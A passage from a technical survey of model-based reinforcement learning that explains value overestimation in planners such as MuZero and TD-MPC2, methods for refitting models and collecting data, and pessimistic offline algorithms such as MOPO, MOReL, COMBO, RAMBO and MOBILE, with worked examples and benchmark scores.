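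They attribute MuZero's success to averaging. Tree search scores an action by the mean value of the positions explored below it, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. In Go, the mean of 15 or 30 successive predictions was much more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

However, Guei and colleagues computed these averages along recorded games. A real search returns most often to the branches with the highest estimates, which gives overestimates extra weight. Averaging also can't correct a model that overvalues an entire branch. When they increased the number of simulations, play improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in Pong. It got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman beyond a few thousand simulations. Errors that build up over longer predictions or the weakening influence of the policy prior could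 cause this decline.

### The planner and the policy network in TD-MPC2

In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the agent's actions. A separate policy network proposes some of the candidate plans and supplies the next action in the value function's training targets. The value function therefore estimates the policy network's return, using data the planner collected. If the policy network selects an action the planner never takes, the estimated value of that action is an extrapolation.

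*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the returns the policy network earned. The estimates were too high by 15% for a simulated one-legged hopper and by 231% for a trotting dog. On two tasks with a humanoid that has 61 control dimensions, they were too high by 746% and 2,159%. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) suggests why the overestimation is larger on high-dimensional tasks. Training moves the network's actions towards a nearby peak of the value function, and with many dimensions this is unlikely to be the peak that the planner found.

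An agent normally corrects an overestimate by acting on it, but a planner can prevent that correction. Lin and colleagues give the example of a small graph with two end states, one of them overvalued. Starting on the left, the planner finds a reward of 10 within its short lookahead and takes it, so it never visits the overvalued state. Starting on the right, it relies on the wrong value and goes to the worse end state. An agent that followed its value function without planning would have visited the overvalued state early and learned its true value.

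TD-MPC2 performed well on some tasks despite large overestimates, perhaps because much of the overestimate is common to all candidate plans and so does not change their ranking. Lin and colleagues point out that planning ahead also reduces the weight of the final value estimate. This is a less likely explanation, because the reduction is only 3% with a three-step plan and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Their remedy rewards the policy network for choosing actions that are likely under the planner's stored action distributions. The policy is trained to maximize

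$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + \beta\log\mu(a|s)\,\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the planner's distribution and the $\alpha$ term encourages varied actions. The planner itself stays unrestricted. The change greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks and more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid tasks. On the two tasks where they tried it, a network that only imitated the planner did almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the network's actions within the data.

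*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) introduces BMPC, a method that also trains the network to imitate the planner. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used BMPC's stronger policy to test TD-MPC2's value function on the dog-running task. A version trained without the planner greatly undervalued the policy and gave every episode almost the same value. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, but the values were still too low. TD-MPC2 can therefore overvalue its own network's actions and undervalue those of a better policy. This undervaluation resembles the failure of He and colleagues' early models on later policies.

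### Measurements on newer agents

*DPMPC* (Ye and Elsheikh, 2026) measured the value error of three successors to TD-MPC2 by comparing each value estimate with the return of the planner, which chooses the agent's actions. BMPC and BOOM train the policy network to stay close to the planner, but they represent the planner's choice of action as a single bell curve. If the planner sometimes steers left and sometimes right, the curve may be centred on going straight, which the planner never does. DPMPC uses a diffusion model, which can represent several peaks.

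The table gives the average error on a humanoid running task, as a percentage of the true return, after different amounts of training.

| Agent | 0.4 million steps | 1.2 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 82% | 55% | 76% |
| BOOM | 69% | 59% | 29% |
| DPMPC | 51% | 6.5% | 6.8% |

On the dog-running task, the final errors averaged about 5%, 10% and 1% over three runs. They are not directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' percentages, which used the policy network's return. The diffusion model's share of the improvement is also unclear, because the three agents differ in other ways. When Ye and Elsheikh replaced the diffusion model with a bell curve inside DPMPC, they reported lower returns but did not report value errors.

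The overestimates of several hundred percent thus apply to the original TD-MPC2, and its best successor has a much more accurate value function. But the new figures describe behaviour that the planner carries out. They are comparable to He and colleagues' test of a model on its own policy, and do not show how accurately the agent values plans it considered and rejected.

Bringing the network closer to the planner has not solved the hardest tasks. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues' method, trained for three million steps, scored 852 on humanoid running, while TD-MPC2, trained for two million, scored 196. On the harder of two balancing tasks, however, Lin and colleagues' method scored 98 and TD-MPC2 scored 102. The paper's own method, PL-MPC, lowers the value at the end of a plan when several value networks give different estimates,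 and also changes how the value function and policy learn. It scored 387 on the same balancing task, and 206 without the penalty for disagreement. This suggests that unreliable values at the ends of plans were still misleading the planner, but scores varied widely among the three runs.

The evidence for MuZero's descendants is mostly game scores. The study by He and colleagues deliberately left out auxiliary losses, and cautions that its results may not apply to agents that use them. EfficientZero is one such agent, adding a latent consistency loss and other changes to MuZero. *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025) reports that EfficientZero raised the average Atari score from 56% to 194% of human level with about two hours of play per game. Popovici added only the consistency loss to MuZero and found that it helped in some of three Atari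 games, while a loss for reconstructing the image did not. Hamrick and colleagues had also tried reconstruction, which made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change their overall results. None of these studies of auxiliary losses repeats the test of a model on policies from other stages of training, so they don't show whether a consistency loss makes the model more accurate for new policies or only speeds up learning.

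## Refitting the model and collecting new data as the policy improves

An agent can update an outdated value target by refitting the model to existing data, but it must collect new data from the environment to update an outdated occupancy. Methods for collecting that data differ mainly in how they choose what to try next.

### Refitting to the new value function

Refitting alone repairs the swapped model if the log contains both actions at $s$. Once the target is the value function of the planner's proposal, "$a$ then $d$", the loss on each action rises from 0 to 81. The planner can then switch to "$b$ then $d$" before the agent acts on the faulty plan.

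Refitting can stop when the planner no longer changes its policy. Suppose $\pi$ is optimal in the model, and the model correctly predicts the average of $V^\pi$ at the next state for every action in every state. Then no single change of action improves $\pi$ in the model. Because the model evaluates each of these changes correctly, none improves $\pi$ in the environment either, so $\pi$ is also optimal there. This check requires accurate predictions only for the value function of the final policy, whereas a guarantee given in advance has to cover every deterministic policy. The check still needs data on every action, including those that $\pi$ never takes.

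Farahmand's iterative method makes refitting part of value iteration, a planning procedure that repeatedly applies the Bellman update for the best action in each state. Round $k$ refits the model to the current value estimate, $V_k$. After $K$ rounds, as Farahmand proves, the policy's average shortfall from the optimum is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\bar C\,\max_k\,(\varepsilon_k + \gamma e_k) + 2\gamma^K R_{\max}\Big].$$

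Here $e_k$ is the model's error about $V_k$ on the data, $\varepsilon_k$ is the error in fitting the next value estimate, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The coefficient $\bar C$ compares the data with the state-action pairs that any sequence of policies could reach. It is at least 1, and infinite if some sequence reaches a pair missing from the data. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\bar C = 1$ and rewards up to 1, a model error of 0.01 per round can cause a loss of up to 1.6, and the last term falls below 0.1 after 78 rounds.

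The bound requires the model class to contain, for each value function, some model that predicts it well. No single model has to predict them all, which makes this requirement easier for small models to meet.

A model can be fitted to targets other than value functions. Abachi and colleagues fit it to reproduce the gradient of the current policy's performance, because a planner that improves its policy by small gradient steps needs only the direction of the next step. Their algorithm refits the model in each round, since the next policy has a different gradient.

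A model fitted only to the latest value function may be inaccurate for the next one. In *The Value-improvement Path* (2020), Dabney and colleagues argue that an agent should treat predicting the value functions of its successive policies as a single problem. *VIPer* (Abachi, Voelcker and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to decision-aware models to help them generalize. It gives a theoretical justification for linear and tabular problems and proposes an implementation for larger ones.

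Fitting past value functions helps if the next one is close to a weighted sum of them. It would not have helped with the swapped model if every earlier policy had played $c$ in $y$. In the closest experimental evidence, Grimm and colleagues found a modest, uneven gain on Atari when their model also had to predict the values of earlier policies.

### Why one batch of data is not enough

Refitting cannot correct the predicted odds of a jump if the robot's log contains only bridge crossings. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when an agent collects one batch of data, fits a model and plans once. Let $\hat\pi$ be the planner's policy and $\pi'$ any policy to compare it with. Written for rewards, their bound is

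$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{C^{\hat\pi} + C^{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\epsilon_{\text{data}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's shortfall inside the model, $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$ is the model's average error in the transition probabilities on the data, and $R$ is the range of the rewards. $C^\pi$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If 1% of the data are jumps, the always-jump policy has a ratio of 10 for that pair, and if the data contain no jumps, the ratio is infinite.

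No method can avoid $C^{\pi'}$, since an agent can't expect to match a policy whose behaviour it has hardly seen. $C^{\hat\pi}$ is the problem, because $\hat\pi$ is unknown until the data have been collected, and the planner tends to pick policies that visit poorly sampled regions where the model is too favourable. Ross and Bagnell construct examples that reach the bound exactly, so low training error alone doesn't guarantee that the planner's policy will perform well. Sampling all state-action pairs evenly keeps $C^{\hat\pi}$ finite, but the factor then grows with the number of states and actions.

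Their remedy is a loop:

1. Collect half of the new samples by running the current policy, and draw the other half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations.
2. Refit the model to everything collected so far.
3. Plan again with the new model.

The method of refitting must be no-regret, which means that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Fitting to all past data has this property for suitable losses. The bound for the best policy found in any round then becomes

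$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + C^{\pi'}\,\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}\big),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average error of the best single model and $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ shrinks towards zero.

$C^{\hat\pi}$ no longer appears because each round tests the model on data from the policy that the planner found with it. If the planner exploits a model error, the loss in that round is high. The losses can stay high round after round only if no model in the class fits the combined data. So either the loop finds a good policy or the agent needs a better class of models.

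The exploration half of the data matters as much as the half from the planner's own runs, because those runs rarely correct an underestimate. Ross and Bagnell also warn that if exploration data become a small share of the total, the fitted model may become less accurate on them and the loop may settle on a mediocre policy.

In two hovering tasks on a simulated helicopter with 21 state dimensions and four controls, the loop learned to hover well with each of three exploration distributions, while the single-batch method did so with only one. The loop eventually outperformed the expert controller that had supplied some of the exploration data. An earlier method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first and then stalled.

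### Measuring model error with the planner's values

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts every error in the transition probabilities, including errors about irrelevant details. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, explain why earlier work settled for this. The exact expression behind the bound contains the good policy's value function in the model, which the agent cannot compute because it doesn't know the good policy. They derive a different expression that avoids the problem. With $\pi^*$ for the good policy, and $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ for the values of the planner's policy in the model, it reads

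$$\begin{aligned}(1-\gamma)\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big] ={}& \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)\big]\\ &+ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\big[(\hat P - P^*)\hat V\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[(P^* - \hat P)\hat V\big].\end{aligned}$$

The top line measures how much better the good policy's actions look in the model than the planner's policy's actions do. The terms below it measure how much the model overvalues what the planner's policy does and undervalues what the good policy does.

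The swapped model has no discounting, so the terms add up directly. The planner chose "$a$ then $d$", and the good policy is "$b$ then $d$". In the model, $b$ looks 9 points worse than $a$, which contributes $-9$. The model also overvalues $a$ by 9 and undervalues $b$ by 9, so the total is $-9 + 9 + 9 = 9$, which is exactly what the planner lost.

Both model errors depend on $\hat V$, which the agent can compute. The agent can therefore fit the model using a value-aware loss with target $\hat V$, on data from the planner's policy and from an exploration distribution that covers the good policy. It must update the target every round because $\hat V$ changes with the model. If the environment is random and the agent trains on single model samples, it also needs the variance correction from *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*.

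The top line also reduces the computation needed for planning, because the planner only has to choose well at states that the good policy visits, instead of solving the whole model. With a suitable exploration distribution, the computation grows polynomially with the effective horizon, while full planning can take exponentially long. Vemula and colleagues report reductions in data and computation on simulated benchmarks.

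### Using optimism to test the model

An agent that doesn't yet know a good policy can't easily choose an exploration distribution that covers one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) doesn't require such a distribution. Its agent keeps a version space, the set of models that the data have not ruled out. Before each episode, the agent picks the model in this set with the highest predicted value and follows that model's best policy.

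The agent decides which models to keep by how well they predict values. For each recorded transition $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$, let $V_i$ be the value estimate that the agent was using in that episode. The best-fitting model minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big(\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s_i,a_i)\,V_i(s') - V_i(s'_i)\Big)^2,$$

and the version space contains the models whose value predictions stay close to those of the best-fitting one. Old transitions keep their old targets, unlike in Farahmand's method, which applies the newest target to all the data. Each $V_i$ was fixed before its episode began, so the observed values are unbiased measurements of the averages that the model has to predict.

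Optimism uses model exploitation to collect data, by running the policy of whichever model in the version space predicts the highest value. If the true model is in the version space, that predicted value is at least as high as the true optimum. The policy is therefore optimal if it achieves the predicted value, and if it falls short, the data it collects are evidence against the chosen model.

Testing an overestimate can lose a lot of reward. The robot's jump is worth more than the bridge if it succeeds more than 78% of the time, so an optimistic robot keeps jumping until it can rule out a success rate that high. If 70% of its jumps succeed and it sets its upper limit two standard errors above the observed rate, it needs about 140 jumps. About 42 of them end in the ditch, and the 140 jumps together earn about 98 points less than taking the bridge each time.

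Ayoub and colleagues bound the agent's regret, the total reward it misses by not acting optimally from the start. If the true model is a weighted mixture of $d$ known models and episodes last $H$ steps, the regret after $T$ steps grows no faster than $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Taking four times as many steps therefore halves the bound on the average regret per step. The bound does not depend on the number of states. Unlike Ross and Bagnell's proof, this one requires the true model to be in the model class.

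In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, value-targeted regression needed less data than ordinary model fitting when both were combined with optimism. When occasional random actions replaced optimism, value-targeted regression did worse than ordinary fitting. This is a reason for caution about decision-aware training in general, although MuZero does well without optimistic exploration, and Ayoub and colleagues accept that some environments don't require it.

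### Training against the worst policy in advance

Dann and colleagues set out to correct the model before a planner exploits it. They describe training as a game between a model and an adversary that searches for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\big|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\big|.$$

Since the gap is an absolute value, the adversary also searches for policies that the model undervalues. If training reduces the worst gap to $\epsilon$, any planner that searches $\Pi$ loses at most $2\epsilon$.

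Their first guarantee resembles Ross and Bagnell's. In each of $T$ rounds the adversary picks a policy $\pi_t$, and the model then incurs a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}$, its negative log-likelihood on the transitions that $\pi_t$ generates. If the model's regret is $\text{Reg}_T$, the average value gap is at most

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac12\Big(\min_{\hat P}\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\hat P) + \frac{\text{Reg}_T}{T}\Big)}.$$

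As stated, this bound does not vanish in a random environment, because even the true model has a negative log-likelihood above zero. For the robot's jump that loss is 0.61, which gives a bound of about 157 even though the actual gap is zero. An intermediate line of the proof subtracts the environment's own randomness, which makes the bound behave as intended.

Searching over all policies is expensive, so the practical algorithm measures one-step errors instead. It uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn the predicted next states into the real ones. A neural network called the critic estimates this distance by learning to tell real next states from predicted ones. Suppose the model's value functions change by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance between states. Suppose also that no policy's total discounted visits to a state-action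 pair exceed $\kappa$ times that pair's share of the data. Then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big| \le \gamma L_v\,\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[W_1(P^*,\hat P)\big].$$

The coverage constant $\kappa$ serves the same purpose as Ross and Bagnell's ratios, but it applies to every policy at once. If 1% of the robot's data are jumps, $\kappa$ is at least 100, and if the data lack even one action, $\kappa$ is infinite.

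### The Error-MDP and its data-selection loop

To improve coverage, Dann and colleagues define an Error-MDP. It has the same states, actions and transitions as the environment, but its reward for each action is the model's one-step error $W_1(P^*,\hat P)$. A policy that earns a high return in the Error-MDP visits states and actions where the model is wrong. They prove that the worst value gap is at most $\gamma L_v$ times the best return in the Error-MDP.

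They call this a duality and say that finding the worst policy is equivalent to solving the Error-MDP, but the theorem proves only an upper bound. In the robot example, candidate A had the right landing odds but gave the screen a 0.9 chance of being lit after a jump instead of 0.5. If a lit and an unlit screen are one unit apart, and so are the far side and the ditch, the jump earns 0.4 in the Error-MDP and the bound allows a value gap of 3.6, although the true gap is zero. An adversary trained on this reward would make the robot jump just to expose the screen error. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that scoring errors locally gives up the policy-aware part of the original game.

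In each round of the practical loop, a sampling policy collects transitions in the real environment, the critic learns to separate them from the model's predictions, the model learns to reduce the difference, and the sampling policy trains on a mixture of model error and task reward. The task reward keeps the policy reasonably competent, so that it doesn't mostly collect data on the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over.

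The theory covers this loop only partly. One theorem bounds the value gap of the averaged model, but it assumes that every round's data already have good coverage, which is what the loop is meant to achieve. Another guarantees convergence for players that use no-regret methods in a convex game. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so this theorem doesn't directly cover the networks in the experiments.

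In one set of experiments, Dann and colleagues simulated five control tasks, starting from data that under-represented sensitive regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. The table gives prediction errors in those regions. A ratio above 1 means the loop reduced the error.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | Data-selection loop | Ratio, sensitive regions | Ratio, all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
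| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 | 0.72 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 | 1.47 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 | 1.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 | 1.73 |

The baseline trained only on the initial biased data, while the loop could collect new samples from the regions where it was doing badly. The comparison is therefore good evidence that targeted data help, but not that the adversarial loss is better than maximum likelihood. However, giving the new samples too much weight on Hopper raised the error in sensitive regions from 0.077 to 0.119 and made the results vary more between runs.

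In a further experiment, Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million real steps. The baseline collected its data with a policy that pursued only the task reward. They then trained a fresh policy entirely inside each learned simulator and ran it in the real task. Policies trained in the loop's simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulator failed on three. The loop's final simulator was a separate model trained by maximum likelihood on the collected data, so the advantage came from the choice of data. That choice probably mattered because a fresh policy starts out incompetent and visits states that a reward-seeking agent soon stops visiting.

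### Costs, and actions too dangerous to try

| Remedy | New interaction | Main requirement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit to new values | none | log already covers the relevant actions | repeated model fitting |
| Ross and Bagnell's loop | runs every planned policy | exploration data that cover a good policy | bad policies run for real, full planning each round |
| Vemula and colleagues' version | runs every planned policy | exploration data that cover a good policy | bad policies run for real, a new value target each round |
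| Optimism | runs the most promising policy | true model in the class | long tests of overvalued actions, hard planning problem |
| Error-seeking data collection | visits badly modelled regions | freedom to sample there | an extra reinforcement learning problem |

Refitting is the obvious first step, since it requires only computation. If the log lacks the relevant actions, the choice of what to do next depends on how much harm a bad trial would do. A robot that plans with its best-fitting model gives up jumping once its estimate drops below 78%, usually after a handful of jumps instead of 140. But it could abandon a good action just as quickly after a few unlucky landings.

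When one bad trial could destroy the robot, none of the methods that collect new data is acceptable in its basic form. Ross and Bagnell's loop detects a dangerous policy by running it, and optimism favours untested actions. The task reward in Dann and colleagues' loop discourages failure but does not rule it out, and the error reward counteracts this discouragement. In the chemical reactor that Boney and colleagues simulated, a single plan was enough to exceed the pressure limit.

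An agent may be able to make its mistakes in a trusted simulator, as Ross and Bagnell's helicopter did. Dann and colleagues also suggest reweighting an existing dataset towards transitions that the model predicts badly, but did not test this. Reweighting can redirect a model's limited capacity, but it adds no information about actions missing from the log. The agent can only restrict or penalize plans that depend on those actions, as pessimistic methods do.

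## Pessimistic algorithms for learning from a fixed dataset

Pessimistic algorithms lower the estimated value of behaviour that the data cover poorly. Most of them build on MBPO and share its procedure:

1. Fit an ensemble to the dataset by maximum likelihood. An ensemble is a group of neural network models that differ in their random starting weights.
2. Start from states in the dataset and simulate a few steps with the current policy. Each simulated trajectory is a rollout.
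3. Train a value function and a policy on a mixture of simulated and logged transitions, then return to step 2.

The algorithms differ in where they apply pessimism. Only RAMBO changes how the model is trained. The others still train it by maximum likelihood, so their models are not decision-aware.

### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from a mirror image of the simulation lemma, which uses the policy's occupancy in the model, $\hat d^\pi$, and its true value function:

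$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d^\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P^*(s'|s,a)\big)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Subtracting the right-hand side from the predicted value would give the true value, but the agent knows neither $P^*$ nor $V^\pi$. MOPO therefore substitutes an estimate $u(s,a)$ of how wrong the transition probabilities could be. The planner then works in the learned model as usual, with the reward

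$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

If $u$ never understates the error and $\lambda$ is large enough, no policy's penalized value exceeds its true value.

Suppose the robot's log contains many bridge crossings and a few jumps. Five models give the jump a success probability of 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. The average is 0.9, so a planner without a penalty values the jump at 8.1 and chooses it over the bridge, which is worth 7. Let $u$ be the largest distance between any model and the average, which is 0.2 for the jump and zero for the bridge. The far side is worth 10 more than the ditch, so with a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The penalty $\lambda u$ on the jump is 1.8, which lowers its value to 6.3, and the robot takes the bridge.

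The penalized value equals the true value here only because one of the five models happened to be right. If their estimates had all fallen between 0.85 and 0.95, $u$ would have been 0.05 and the jump's value 7.65, so the robot would have jumped.

This example uses disagreement within the ensemble, which MOPO tests as a variant. In its published penalty, each network predicts a bell curve for the next state, and $u$ is the largest standard deviation among these predictions. This also penalizes randomness that the model has learned correctly. If the jump really succeeded 90% of the time and every network had learned this, the standard deviation would be 0.3. With $\lambda = 9$, the jump's value would fall from 8.1 to 5.4, and the robot would give up the better action. In practice, $\lambda$ is a setting to tune.

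Yu and colleagues found that the penalty mattered most when the task differed from the one in the data. They took data from a half-cheetah robot learning to run and changed the reward so that the robot also had to jump. With the penalty, MOPO's average return was 4,017. Without it, the average was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 between runs. On a standard running dataset for the same robot, the penalty made no difference. MOPO's ability to generalize was also limited. A four-legged robot whose data showed it running straight ahead learned to run at 30 degrees, but at 60 and 90 degrees it did worse than the best episodes in the data.

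### MOReL: a halting state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide the state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. They add an absorbing state called HALT to the model and send every unknown pair there. With $U$ for the set of unknown pairs, the planner uses

$$\hat P_p(\cdot\,|s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT, with certainty} & \text{if } (s,a)\in U \text{ or } s=\text{HALT},\\ \hat P(\cdot\,|s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

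Every step spent in HALT has a reward of $-\kappa$, and rewards in all other states stay the same.

In theory, a state-action pair counts as known only if the agent can guarantee that the model's error there is small. In practice, MOReL trains four networks and calls a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.

For the robot's jump, the largest difference is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2 and $\kappa = 10$, jumping leads to a loss of 10 per step forever, so its value is −90. With a threshold of 0.4, the jump keeps its full value of 8.1. MOPO's gradual penalty avoids this abrupt change. It also lets a policy take a slightly uncertain step and then return to familiar states, which a halting state makes impossible.

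*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) truncates simulated rollouts at unreliable state-action pairs without adding a negative reward, and proves this equivalent to planning with a halting state worth zero. This is cautious only if continuing would be worth more than zero. In a task where every step has a negative reward, planning could favor halting.

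Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same planner using a model without pessimism. Without pessimism, the planner at first did about as well as several methods that use no model, but after a few hundred policy updates its real performance fell on three of four simulated robots. MOReL improved almost steadily, and its predicted values never rose far above the returns it earned. Its results still depended heavily on the data. On a four-legged robot, it reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with data from an untrained one.

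### COMBO: low values for simulated data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, dispense with uncertainty estimates. They put the caution into the training of the value function, which minimizes

$$\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\,[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_f}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the simulated rollouts, $D$ the dataset, $d_f$ a mixture of logged and simulated data, and $y$ the usual Bellman target. The squared term fits the value function to the targets. The term with $\beta$ lowers values on simulated pairs and raises them on logged ones. With a separate value for each pair, the result of one update is

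$$Q(s,a) = y - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $d$ is the pair's share of the log.

Suppose the log contains only bridge crossings, the current policy always jumps, and the mixture is half logged and half simulated. The jump has a share of 0.1 in the simulation and zero in the log, so its fraction is $0.1/0.05 = 2$. The bridge's fraction is −2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the update lowers the jump's value from 8.1 to 7.1 and raises the bridge's from 7 to 8, so the robot now chooses the bridge.

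COMBO would apply the same penalty even if the model predicted the jump exactly, because the penalty depends on how much more common a pair is in simulation than in the log, not on how well the model generalizes. COMBO doesn't use uncertainty estimates, which removes one source of error, but the agent still has to choose $\beta$.

### RAMBO: a model trained to lower the policy's value

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) puts the caution into the model's transition probabilities by changing them adversarially. The objective is

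$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal{M}_D}\;\hat J(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_D$ is a version space of models that fit the data well. Ayoub and colleagues' optimistic agent follows the model in such a set that predicts the highest value. RAMBO trains against the one that predicts the lowest.

Training alternates between the two sides. The policy changes to increase $\hat J(\pi)$, and the model changes to reduce

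$$\lambda\,\hat J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\log\hat P(s'|s,a)\big].$$

The likelihood term keeps the model close to the logged transitions. If the log is consistent with any success probability between 0.6 and 0.95 for the robot's jump, the model moves towards 0.6 and the jump's value towards 5.4. If the log contains no jumps, the model can predict certain failure without lowering the likelihood. Adversarial training can be unstable, and a successor called ROMI tries to correct this.

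### MOBILE: disagreement about Bellman updates

MOBILE (2023) lets each model in the ensemble compute its own Bellman update and measures how much the results differ:

$$u(s,a) = \operatorname{Std}_{i}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P_i,\;a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a')\Big].$$

It then subtracts $\beta\,u(s,a)$ from the target for $Q(s,a)$. For the five models of the robot's jump, the updates are 6.3, 8.1, 8.1, 9 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.99. With $\beta = 1$, the jump is worth 7.11, so the robot jumps. With $\beta = 1.2$, it is worth 6.92, so the robot takes the bridge.

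MOBILE's penalty excludes disagreement that doesn't affect values, such as whether the robot's screen will be lit, while a penalty on predicted states includes it. But MOBILE's penalty depends on the current value function. In the example with states $x$ and $y$, suppose half the models predict that action $a$ leads to $x$ and half that it leads to $y$. While the policy plays $c$ in $y$, both states are worth 1 and the penalty is zero. When the policy switches to $d$, state $y$ becomes worth 10 and the standard deviation rises to 4.5. The penalty therefore reflects the disagreement only after the agent has updated its values.

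### Rollout length

Keeping rollouts short is itself a precaution, because errors have few steps in which to accumulate. On the standard benchmark, MOPO used rollouts of one or five steps, depending on the dataset. MOReL can allow longer rollouts because HALT ends a trajectory when the models disagree. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these techniques are compatible and offers a framework that can combine MOReL's halting rule, MOPO's penalty and COMBO's policy update.

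The drawback is that the agent must rely on its value function for everything after the last simulated step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value estimate at the end of a five-step rollout is discounted by only 5%.

### Why uncertainty estimates are the weak part

A penalty works only if it is large where the model is wrong, and neural networks don't guarantee this. The MOPO paper acknowledges this limitation of its own error estimate. Models in an ensemble learn from the same data and usually have the same design, so they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The planner makes this worse because it searches for actions with high penalized values, which include actions whose errors the penalty understates.

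The COMBO paper compared MOPO's uncertainty estimate with the model's actual error on the two tasks whose rewards differed from those in the data, and found that the estimate predicted the error poorly. The paper suggests that this is a major reason why COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task and MOPO only 4,017. However, an experiment in the MOPO paper casts doubt on this explanation. With the model's true error in place of the estimate, MOPO scored 3,819 on the same task, slightly less than with the estimate, so better uncertainty estimates alone would probably not have closed the gap.

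An ensemble's disagreement can also indicate how large its rollout errors are. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) measured a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and accumulated rollout error on one half-cheetah dataset. They used an ensemble of 100 models and evaluated it on the same kind of data it was trained on, which is an easier test than a new task.

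### Benchmark scores from 2020 to 2026

Most papers on these methods report results on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets. Its locomotion part has three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and four kinds of data. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Mixed" or "medium-replay" data contain everything collected during part of a policy's training, and "medium-expert" data combine data from a partly trained policy and a fully trained one. A score of 0 matches the performance of a random policy, and 100 matches that of an expert.

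In 2020, MOReL averaged 64 on the twelve locomotion datasets and MOPO averaged 37. In Ni and colleagues' 2026 comparison, MOPO averages 70, COMBO 67, RAMBO 69 and MOBILE 80. VIPO, a 2025 method, has the highest average, 83.6. EDAC, which uses no model, averages 76, more than MOPO, COMBO or RAMBO. Since MOPO's score nearly doubled, part of the apparent progress must come from tuning, implementation and newer versions of the datasets.

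NeoRL is a harder benchmark with the same robots. Its data come from more deterministic policies and so cover fewer actions. VIPO also has the highest average score on NeoRL, 73.3.

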